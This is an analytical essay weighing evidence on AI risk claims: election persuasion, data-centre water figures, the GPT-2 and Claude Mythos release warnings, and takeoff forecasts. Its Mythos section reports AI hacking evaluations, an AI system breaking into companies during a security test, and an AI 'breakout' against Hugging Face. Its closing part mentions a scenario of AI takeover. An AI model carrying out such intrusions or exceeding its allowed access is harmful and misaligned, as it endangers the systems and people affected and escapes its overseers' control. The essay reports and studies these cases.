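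Still, a close election can be decided by less than a percentage point, and the share of people who consult chatbots may grow. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could decide which positions its models will argue for. A single developer with a popular chatbot could then push its large existing audience in one direction. The experiments strongly support the premise that AI can persuade people, but they don't show whether it will reach enough people outside a study.

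### Is this a fair change of subject?

Someone who feared deepfakes in January 2024 and fears persuasive chatbots today may have learned from the evidence, or may have found a new argument to protect the same conclusion. Critics make a similar complaint about changing arguments for existential risk. We can tell the difference by checking whether people had described the chatbot risk separately before the argument about deepfakes failed, and whether it has independent support.

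Persuasion by chatbot is at least a danger worth studying. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier described a version in which chatbots form relationships with people on social media and then feed them misinformation. They set it aside as entirely speculative, which was fair at the time. The experiments have since provided direct evidence that chatbots can persuade people without anyone falling for a fake video. They do not show that the 2024 forecasts were right, because those forecasts were about a flood of false content, not long conversations.

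A new pathway can pass this test while the total risk still falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gave a 20% chance that deepfakes would swing a major election in the next few years and a 10% chance that chatbots would. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If she lowers the figure for deepfakes to 5%, the total falls to 14.5%. To keep it at 28%, she would have to raise the figure for chatbots to about 24%. The experiments may justify some increase, but she should be able to say how much and why. If her total stays the same however many pathways fail, her conclusion does not depend on the arguments for it.

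Concerns about fraud and sexual imagery are better supported. The sceptics who dismissed the fear about elections named both as real problems. The argument from demand and attention does not apply to either, because neither needs a mass audience. A scammer with a cloned voice needs to convince only one person, and a fake sexual image can harm the person it depicts even if everyone who sees it knows that it is fake. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that better technology could make scams more convincing, though they deny this for political misinformation. But these are harms to individuals, so they do not support the claim about elections.

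The hardest case is the loss of trust. Before the midterms, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' worry that voters would start to doubt what is real. Afterward, Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that the bigger threat was a slow erosion of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. People had raised this concern earlier. Simon, Altay and Mercier discussed the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, and found limited evidence that it works. They added that it does not require AI, since Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before. Ahmed's view has some separate support from his own research on deepfakes in several countries. But if no election result can count against the claim, its supporters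 need to name something else that could, such as surveys that track the same people's trust in genuine recordings as deepfakes spread.

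## Water use by data centres: when the error is in the size of the number

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, so hardly anyone denies that more data centres would use more of it, whereas the sceptics about deepfakes denied that more fakes would mean more deceived voters. The dispute is about how much water data centres use. Karen Hao, a technology journalist, got this badly wrong in her 2025 bestseller *Empire of AI*. She wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 or so residents. That multiple was the specific claim, and the wider risk is that the growth of AI leaves people short of water.

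### Litres and cubic metres

Local activists had found the data centre's figure, 169 litres of drinking water a second, in a 347-page filing by Google. For the residents, Hao used a reply from the local water agency to a freedom-of-information request, which gave a figure of 5,097,946.72 for 2019. She took this to be litres, and an endnote in the book set out the sum:

169 litres × 31,536,000 seconds in a year = 5,329,584,000 litres

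5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 = 1,045

Andy Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (November 2025) showed that this could not be right. Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and claims no expertise in water. He divided the residents' supposed total by the number of people and days and got about 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a person needs to drink. He suspected that the agency had counted in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each. Another of its documents listed 54,148,639 cubic metres for the whole water system, and Cerrillos accounts for roughly a tenth of that. Correcting for the factor of 1,000 gives about 159 litres per resident per day, close to the Chilean average, and reduces the ratio from 1,045 to 1.045.

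Hao had suspected the same mistake before publication. In an exchange with Masley under his post, she explained that her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency about the units and received no answer, and that other journalists and organisations in Chile had then corroborated the number. On 17 December Hao (2025) published a correction, took full responsibility and thanked Masley. She changed the sentence to say that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She attributes the error to a government document that labelled cubic metres as litres. Masley, who had seen the document, said that its table gave only "amounts". They may be describing the same page, because in the text that Hao quoted to him, the word "liters" appears only in the original request, which the agency had copied into its answer.

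### The permitted maximum

Masley called the error 4,500-fold, because he also objected to the 169 litres. This was the most that Google could draw, and its data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, with the same limit, had used about a fifth of it over a year. Hao replied that nobody has established the right discount for an unbuilt data centre, and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain. The choice makes a large difference:

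| Assumed draw | Litres a year | Share of Cerrillos residents' use | Share of the whole system's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum, all year | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
| One fifth of the maximum | 1.07 billion | 21% | 2.0% |

Masley's own estimate is 3% of the system. He rounded the draw up to a million gallons a day and then made an error converting it to a yearly total. Correcting that error gives 2.6%, so his conclusion still holds.

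Later research supports his discount but also shows why the maximum matters. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, found that an American data centre's use on its busiest day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. A limit set for the hottest day therefore greatly overstates a year's use, but a waterworks has to plan for that day's demand. Hao's corrected sentence is defensible as an upper limit, though readers could easily mistake it for a forecast.

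She also corrected the book's claim that AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. Her source was *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study from the University of California, Riverside. It projected that amount for withdrawal, the water that users take from rivers, lakes and the ground. Power stations return most of what they withdraw. The study put consumption, the water that evaporates or is otherwise not returned, at about 9% of the total. Masley added that only 3% would be drinking water, but he based this on a forecast for all American data centres in 2028. The study's own estimate for cooling AI servers worldwide comes to about 2%, so he was again roughly right despite using the wrong number.

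### A bottle of water per email

The same study started the comparison with a bottle of water. Li and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre for every 10 to 50 replies of 150 to 300 words. They counted water for cooling and water for generating electricity:

water per reply = energy per reply × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-station water per kWh)

The overhead is the electricity a data centre draws for each unit that reaches its servers. With American averages, the total is 0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.0169 litres, or about 17 millilitres, of which only 2.2 millilitres were for cooling.

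In September 2024 the ratio became one bottle per email. Verma and Tan wrote in the *Washington Post* article *A Bottle of Water Per Email* that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify", but other outlets, including Fortune (2024), repeated the precise figure of 519 millilitres for a 100-word email by GPT-4. Shaolei Ren, one of the Riverside researchers, had supplied the estimate, which assumed 140 watt-hours (Wh) per email, 35 times the energy assumed for GPT-3. Multiplying 0.14 kWh by the same two water figures, without a separate allowance for overhead, gives 517 millilitres, so the higher energy assumption accounts for nearly all of the increase.

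Ren did not publish his derivation of the 140 Wh. In *I might have found the specific way ...*, Masley reconstructed it from Ren's remarks on a podcast. Masley thinks that Ren took measurements of a much smaller model and scaled them up in proportion to GPT-4's rumoured total size. But GPT-4 reportedly used only about a sixth of its parameters at a time, and the measurements came from a less efficient set-up than a commercial service would use. Masley concludes that the estimate was 50 to 250 times too high. His reconstruction is plausible but unconfirmed. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley said that the researcher behind the figure no longer agrees with it.

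In August 2025, Google published measurements from its own servers in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water. *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that the water figure excludes the water used to generate electricity. Adding that water, at the American average per unit of electricity used by Li and colleagues, brings the total to about 1 millilitre.

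| Estimate | Energy per reply | Water counted | Water per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Li and colleagues | 4 Wh | cooling and electricity | 17 ml |
| GPT-4, 100-word email, Ren for the *Washington Post* | 140 Wh | cooling and electricity | 519 ml |
| Gemini, median prompt, Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | cooling only | 0.26 ml |
| The same prompt with electricity added | 0.24 Wh | cooling and electricity | about 1 ml |

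Ren's figure is about 2,000 times Google's because it is based on nearly 600 times as much energy per reply, with about 3.4 times as much water counted for each unit of energy. A gap this large can arise without anyone making up a number. Some of it may reflect real progress, since Google reports that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. That implies about 8 Wh a year earlier, which is still far below the 140 Wh behind Ren's figure.

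Outsiders cannot check Google's figure, and it excludes training. It is also a median, so the small share of prompts that use far more energy barely affects it. Multiplying it by the number of prompts would probably understate the total. The French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a typical reply in an assessment of its model's whole life cycle.

### The same water at different scales

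The corrected figure gives people no reason to feel guilty about the water their chatbot use consumes. Someone who asks for 20 replies a day would use about 10 litres at a bottle per reply, but uses only 20 millilitres at 1 millilitre per reply. Masley puts the average American's total water footprint, including food and goods, at 422 gallons (about 1,600 litres) a day, so even the inflated figure is less than 1% of the total.

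When a risk consists of an amount, its seriousness depends on what the amount is compared with, such as a person's footprint, a country's supply or one town's spare capacity. Correcting the amount changes all of these ratios by the same factor, but some may remain large enough to matter. The corrected number is also evidence about the risk. Readers of Hao's book can use it to recalculate, whereas readers of the Air Force drone story had to go back to what they believed before once the story was discredited.

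Data centres account for a small share of American water consumption. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports an estimate that 472 large American data centres use about 300 billion litres a year, roughly three-quarters of it to generate electricity. In *The AI water issue is fake*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Masley's figure for national freshwater consumption of 132 billion gallons a day, or about 182 trillion litres a year. The 472 data centres' share is therefore about 0.16%. This omits smaller data centres, but including them could hardly raise the share enough to make data centres a national water crisis.

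In Newton County, Georgia, a new data centre requested 6 million gallons of water a day. That is less than 0.005% of national consumption, but Han and colleagues report that it could use up the county's entire surplus. "We just don't have the water", a representative of the water authority said. If peak demand there is six times the average, the data centre would use only about a million gallons on an ordinary day, but the county would still need enough pipes and treatment works to supply 6 million. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a more extreme case from Wisconsin, where a Microsoft facility averages 23,000 gallons a day, which would hardly register in annual statistics, but requested 700,000 a day at peak.

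A data centre in a dry climate is not necessarily a problem. Maricopa County in Arizona is a desert with many data centres, but Masley calculates that they take 0.12% of its water, while golf courses take nearly 4%. But *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) reports that the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers and about 70% of the industry's water-scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water where it is scarce. Neither figure is a substitute for checking the particular supply.

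Masley writes that he has not found one place in America where a data centre's normal operation has harmed access to water. This is reassuring about existing sites but is weaker evidence about new ones, because no shortage occurs if a utility refuses a request for water or the developer switches to a cooling system that uses none. Han and colleagues complain that people then treat the unmet demand as if it had been zero. They estimate that by 2030 American data centres could need new peak water capacity comparable to New York City's average daily supply. Ren, the researcher behind the bottle figure, is one of the co-authors.

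### Objections to the correction

Some readers drew a much broader conclusion from Hao's mistake. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* presents the mistake as the best-known debunked case of a thoroughly exaggerated problem, and concludes that the industry has done some bad things but wasting water is not one of them. That is true for chatbot replies and national totals, but correcting one ratio in Chile does not show that it is true for every county.

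Molly Taft, writing for WIRED (2025), accepted that Hao's number was wrong but thought that a single facility asking for more than 100% of what a city's residents use was "still nothing to sneeze at". Chile was nearing its fifteenth straight year of drought. Google had already halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effect of climate change on the aquifer, so the case for caution did not depend on Hao's multiple. A commenter under Masley's post argued that the corrected ratio is more worrying, because a water source able to supply a thousand times the residents' needs would have no trouble supplying the residents, whereas one that must suddenly supply twice as much might run short. This argument assumes that the source could have met the larger demand, which nobody had shown.

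The experts Taft interviewed took a middle position. Fengqi You of Cornell University saw no nationwide crisis but expected big problems in places already under water stress. Jonathan Koomey, who studies computing's energy use, said people tend to exaggerate computers' environmental impact, but that each proposed facility needs its own assessment. He also doubts that the water used by power stations should count towards a data centre's footprint, since other industries rarely include it. Secrecy makes it harder to assess individual facilities. One Oregon city fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid disclosing how much water a Google data centre used.

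Critics also object to the comparisons with golf and burgers. Belshaw, responding to an earlier essay by Masley, called them "whataboutism". Comparison is the only way to tell whether an amount is large. But Taft suggests that many people are really asking whether AI is worth any water at all, and no measurement can settle that.

In Chile, local complaints about data centres' water use have continued since the figure was corrected. Blue Community's *Wetland but no Water* (2026) reproduces the opening of a *Guardian* report from May about a law student who had watched the Quilicura wetland, north of Santiago, dry up. According to the headline, data centres are making the drought worse. Because the wetland dried up during a long drought, its condition alone doesn't show how much of the loss is due to data centres.

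### Electricity

None of these corrections changes the figures for data centres' total electricity use. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17%, and projects 945 to 950 for 2030. These figures cover all computing in data centres, not just AI. For the United States, Han and colleagues cite a projection that data centres will use 6.7% to 12% of national electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. Ren's figure of 140 Wh exaggerated the electricity used for one email, but the agency's totals do not depend on it. Efficiency gains per prompt do not guarantee a lower total. Google's electricity consumption kept growing from 2023 to 2024, even as its engineers made the software more efficient.

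Saving water can also increase electricity demand. Google says that its new data centres in places under high water stress will normally use air cooling. Han and colleagues report that evaporative cooling at one company's planned sites in Louisiana cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling, at the time of year when the grid is under most strain.

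## From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos: whether repeated false alarms discredit the next one

Karen Hao's figure for the Chilean data centre was wrong when she published it, and a reader who knew the units could prove it. A warning about what a new AI model might do is harder to disprove, because usually the only evidence against it is that time passes without the predicted harm. People then call it a *false alarm*, meaning a warning that wasn't followed by the kind of harm it described, and they take the next warning less seriously. The standard example in AI is GPT-2.

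### Nine months of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening for a page or more of coherent prose, though on familiar subjects such as Brexit it managed this only about half the time. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed malicious uses OpenAI could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version.

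The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from press coverage, such as Robitzski's (2019) *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release*, and does not appear in OpenAI's post. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that other researchers could reproduce the model. The paraphrase was natural, but it made a tentative precaution sound like a firm conclusion.

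Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that many academics complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it back to get media attention. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had copied OpenAI's gradual approach for a similar model. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

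OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Cornell researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. With the final release, OpenAI reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and that its own detector, at about 95% accuracy, was not accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said that it could not know about every threat and that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

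OpenAI confirmed that GPT-2 was capable of much of the misuse it feared, but found hardly anyone misusing it. The nine months before the full model's release were a poor test of that model, because the public had only the smaller versions. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* nonetheless treats the feared harms as having never happened.

### The same people, seven years later

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and did not release it to the public either. Three of the people who had signed OpenAI's post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had since helped to found Anthropic. This time the fear was hacking. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google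 and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme.

Anthropic gave much more detail than OpenAI had in 2019. One flaw Anthropic described had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working attacks 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Romero (2026) argues in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that OpenAI had been cautious because it did not know what its model could do, whereas Anthropic was cautious because it did know.

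Much of the alarm in the press went beyond Anthropic's claims. Thomas Friedman wrote in the *New York Times* that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told people not to panic. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that the testers had switched off sandboxing, a protection that confines an attack to one part of a computer. He also argued that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. But he accepted the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defences needed attention.

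Newport made a similar historical argument in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 exploitable flaws, some of them decades old. On a standard benchmark, the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, which Newport called solid incremental progress. But that also means the model failed about half as often as before, and the Firefox results suggest a much bigger jump. Those results came from Anthropic, though, and Newport advised discounting almost everything AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it.

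### Independent checks

The UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique of research on scheming, published its own tests that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

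In May the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck alone would produce an improvement at least that large about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders watching, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once given network access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Friedman's claim about any major infrastructure system went much further than this finding.

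Other evidence supports the critics more directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, with both finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. The security company AISLE tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight recognised it. Newport cited this result, but a reader pointed out in a comment on his essay that AISLE had shown the models the faulty function directly, often with hints. Anthropic's model had started from the whole program. AISLE itself called its result an upper limit on what the small models would achieve searching unaided.

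Mythos Preview also had a disappointing result on curl, widely used and heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of it. Much of the argument had conflated the two. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the trend's pace, a comparable model would therefore have arrived by about November 2026.

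Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262% higher than in 2025. But Project Glasswing was paying for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. It is therefore defensible to call Mythos "incremental" at finding flaws, though the word poorly describes its ability to exploit them.

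### The quiet two months

In early June Anthropic released its new Mythos models more widely, with guardrails on the public version. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that the world had not ended and that the model was suddenly no longer too dangerous. He saw the same people repeating their 2019 routine: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat."

But Anthropic had said in April that it intended to release models of this class once it had developed safeguards and tried them on a less capable model. Marcus may be right that the guardrails were inadequate, but the release was not a change of plan.

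The uneventful spring is also weak evidence against the warning, because the warning was about wide availability and only some fifty organisations had access. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worried reader expected a 50% chance of a serious attack in two months of open release, and a 2% chance while Anthropic restricted access. Two quiet months would have halved her odds that the worry was justified if the model had been open to everyone, but with access restricted they should have lowered those odds by only 2%.

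The critics have a better argument in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. Its hacking ability was close to that of the early version of Mythos Preview, yet no catastrophe followed. Epoch replies that the version Anthropic gave its partners was considerably stronger. The launch is still evidence against the prediction that disaster would follow as soon as a model with the early version's abilities reached the public.

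Within days of the public release of Fable, the more constrained version of Mythos, Anthropic shut it off because the US government had classified it as a dangerous weapon. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought Fable itself was not the main issue. Like Marcus and Newport, he called it "another incremental improvement", but he drew a more worrying conclusion. If Mythos is just one step in steady progress, he argued, other companies' models will have the same abilities within months and open-source ones in less than a year. Nobody can recall an open model or prevent users from removing its guardrails. The AI Security Institute therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time in which defenders can prepare.

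The quiet as of June also looks less reassuring given incidents the public learned about later. Willison (2026) notes that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, in one case by guessing passwords, and that Google confirmed this only months later. The attack on Hugging Face, which ChinaTalk called the first AI breakout to make headlines, followed in July. Neither case fits Friedman's fear of criminals attacking infrastructure, since the agents were taking tests and guessing passwords requires no great skill. But both involved real companies, unlike the British simulations.

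### The doctor who was wrong three times

Scott Alexander answered arguments like Marcus's well before Mythos, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether that dose is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, ignores the next warning, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

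Alexander argues that the doctor had made no failed predictions. The doctor had said that each dose might be dangerous, which is compatible with a safe outcome. Alexander thinks people reason the same way about AI when they argue that people who worried about earlier, smaller models are discredited because those models caused no disaster.

How much each safe step should count depends on how much danger the warning claimed. Alexander works this out for the fear that sending new weapons to Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. One theory gives each delivery a 2% chance of doing so, and the other gives it no chance. If the theories start at even odds, three deliveries without an attack multiply the odds of the first by 0.98 three times:

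1 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941

Odds of 0.941 to 1 are a probability of 48.5%, so three safe steps have hardly lowered the theory's probability. The same calculation drastically lowers the probability of a bolder theory.

| Danger per step, according to the theory | Chance of three safe steps if the theory is right | Probability of the theory afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.1% | 48.5% |
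| 10% | 72.9% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

It would take 109 safe steps to lower the probability of the 2% theory to 10%, but only one to lower the probability of the 90% theory below that.

How much GPT-2's release discredits the warnings about it depends on which warning the reader judges. Someone who took the headlines to mean that release would almost certainly cause serious harm should have been much less confident in that claim by 2020. OpenAI's own post listed uses the company could imagine and expressed doubt about its decision. It reads more like a warning of a few per cent chance of serious harm, and one uneventful release is only weak evidence against that.

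### When the danger grows with each step

The table assumes that the danger is the same at every step. Statisticians call this danger the *hazard*, the chance that something happens at a given step if it has not happened already. But the hazard of a drug rises with the dose, because every substance, even water, is toxic at some dose.

Alexander contrasts this with the character Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will cancel future elections and rule as dictators if they win. When they do win, this doesn't happen. The risk she fears is roughly constant from one Republican victory to the next, so every normal term is a reason to lower one's estimate of it. Someone who raised his estimate because of her should return to his earlier one once she is discredited, like the readers of the drone story.

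An invented example shows how much the difference matters. A drug comes in ten doses of increasing size. Under one theory, some dose is lethal and is equally likely to be any of the ten. Under the other, all ten are safe. The two theories start out equally likely. For comparison, a second drug carries either a 10% risk every time anyone takes it or no risk at all, and these two possibilities also start out equally likely.

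| Safe doses so far | Rising hazard: probability that some dose is lethal | Rising hazard: risk of the next dose | Constant hazard: probability that the drug is risky | Constant hazard: risk of the next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% | 42% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 29% | 7.1% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 9 | 9% | 9.1% | 28% | 2.8% |

With the constant hazard, every safe dose makes the next one less worrying. With the rising hazard, each safe dose should still make the patient more confident that the drug is harmless at all ten doses, but the next dose is riskier than the last because fewer doses remain that could be the lethal one. The doctor's tenth warning is therefore better founded than any of his earlier ones, even though nine safe doses have made him look more foolish than ever.

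### Does the hazard of AI rise?

Alexander thinks it is obvious that AI will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and he would be surprised if it still could not hack important systems in the year 2500. Measurements of hacking ability support him. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, though the institute does not know whether their results represent a new, faster trend.

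Ability is only part of the hazard, however, as the title of Joshua Saxe's newsletter essay "Exploits don't cause cyberattacks" suggests. Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta for four years, published it two days after the Mythos announcement. An attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out and a target that has not repaired the flaw. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. If they keep up, the hazard could stay level or even fall while the models improve, and quiet years would then be real evidence of safety. The drug example leaves this out, because the patient's body does not build new defences between doses.

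For the harms OpenAI listed in 2019, it is harder to defend the claim that the hazard rises as models improve. Better models do write more convincing fake news, but limited attention and trust restrict its effect, as they did with the deepfakes of 2024. Spam and phishing don't face the same limits.

The GPT-2 and Mythos warnings therefore concerned different risks. The uneventful release of a text generator is almost no evidence about what an automated hacker can do. It bears only on how far to trust the people who issued both warnings, and they have rarely withheld models. Between the two episodes, as The Decoder recounts, AI companies generally tested their models, added safeguards and released them. Anthropic did not hold back Opus 4.6 over the 500 flaws it had found, so the Mythos warning carries information that a warning issued for every model would not.

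Distrusting Anthropic or its commercial motives is also no reason to doubt the British tests. Newport's demand for independent checking is reasonable, and the AI Security Institute had met much of it by May.

### Warnings that cannot fail

Alexander's argument defends the cautious doctor, but it can also excuse people who don't deserve it. "This might be the dangerous one" could mean a risk of 90% or one in a million. No number of safe releases could refute someone who says it, because they can always claim to have meant the smaller figure.

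That is a defect in the warning, because one that loses nothing when harm fails to appear had told its audience almost nothing about how likely harm was. It also gives them no way to decide how much caution is worth paying for. Precaution makes sense when

chance of harm × size of the harm it would prevent > cost of the precaution

and someone who has heard only "might" cannot fill in the first term. Alexander writes that since nobody knows where the line is, it is always reasonable to be cautious. Taken literally, that would justify delaying every model forever. His more modest conclusion, that it may be worth checking each time, holds up better because checks are usually cheap.

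By this standard, withholding GPT-2 was hard to justify even in advance, though it did little harm. Several groups could reproduce the model, so withholding it could prevent little. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, raised this objection in 2019 but allowed that the staged release might set a useful precedent. Delaying Mythos's release gave defenders time to repair flaws, which has some value even if no criminal would have found them.

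Neither company attached a probability to its warning. OpenAI listed uses it could "imagine". Anthropic wrote that such abilities would spread before long and that the fallout "could be severe", without giving a date or a measure of severity. Epoch was somewhat more specific in June, judging that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would probably have to patch their software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Epoch gave no number either, but people can count attacks and measure patching times, so its claim could be tested.

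## Sudden takeoff and predicted dates: removing one step from a long argument

OpenAI and Anthropic put no dates on their warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos, so a year without the predicted harm could not refute them. Some of the best-known forecasts of disaster do give dates, and others depend on a particular account of how the disaster would happen. In August 2025, one of those accounts seemed to have failed.

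### A disappointing August

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month to a poor reception, and complaints about its colder manner forced the company to bring back an older model (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). On 9 August David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints a post by David Sacks. Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a rapid *takeoff*, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence, far more capable than any human. He saw instead five American companies producing models of similar ability and repeatedly overtaking one another. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarizes his main point as being that the fear of one model dominating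 all the others now looked far-fetched.

Others in Washington apparently went further. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, an essay on LessWrong, complained that people there were concluding that AI would hardly improve any more and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was no longer a worry. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* blamed the name, arguing that OpenAI had signalled that bigger models were coming and should have saved "GPT-5" for one of them, and that measured progress was still fast. A bad launch would justify calm about AI in general only if it showed that abilities had stopped growing, and abilities were still growing.

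Sacks's argument about clustering is better than that, but the takeoff he described starts when AI does most of the work of improving AI, and few people thought any model could do that in August 2025. The theory did not predict a runaway leader by then, so the lack of one makes the theory only slightly less likely. Sacks was right that the leading companies were closer together than in the best-known takeoff scenario, which had its leading company three to nine months ahead. Its authors later put the real lead at zero to two months. Sacks also wrote that the situation could change.

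He went on to quote the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected many similar models to produce a balance of power instead of one AI that destroys everybody. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, examine a simple model that supports Srinivasan's view. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of sharing human values. If there is only one, people have a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them will share human values, and if the AIs bargain with each other, people survive with something like 30% of the resources. Anyone averse to risking extinction would much prefer the case with many AIs.

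The model fails if the AIs fight instead of bargaining, or if the hostile ones can easily wipe people out whatever the friendly ones do. It also fails if making an AI safe makes it weaker than its rivals. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure which situation is safer. A close race therefore lowers the risk of a catastrophe in which a single system outruns everyone, but its effect on the total risk is unclear.

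### A year in the title

The scenario with the overly large lead was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published that April. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before, and Scott Alexander wrote the parable of the cautious doctor. With three co-authors, they wrote a detailed story in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the AI kills everyone.

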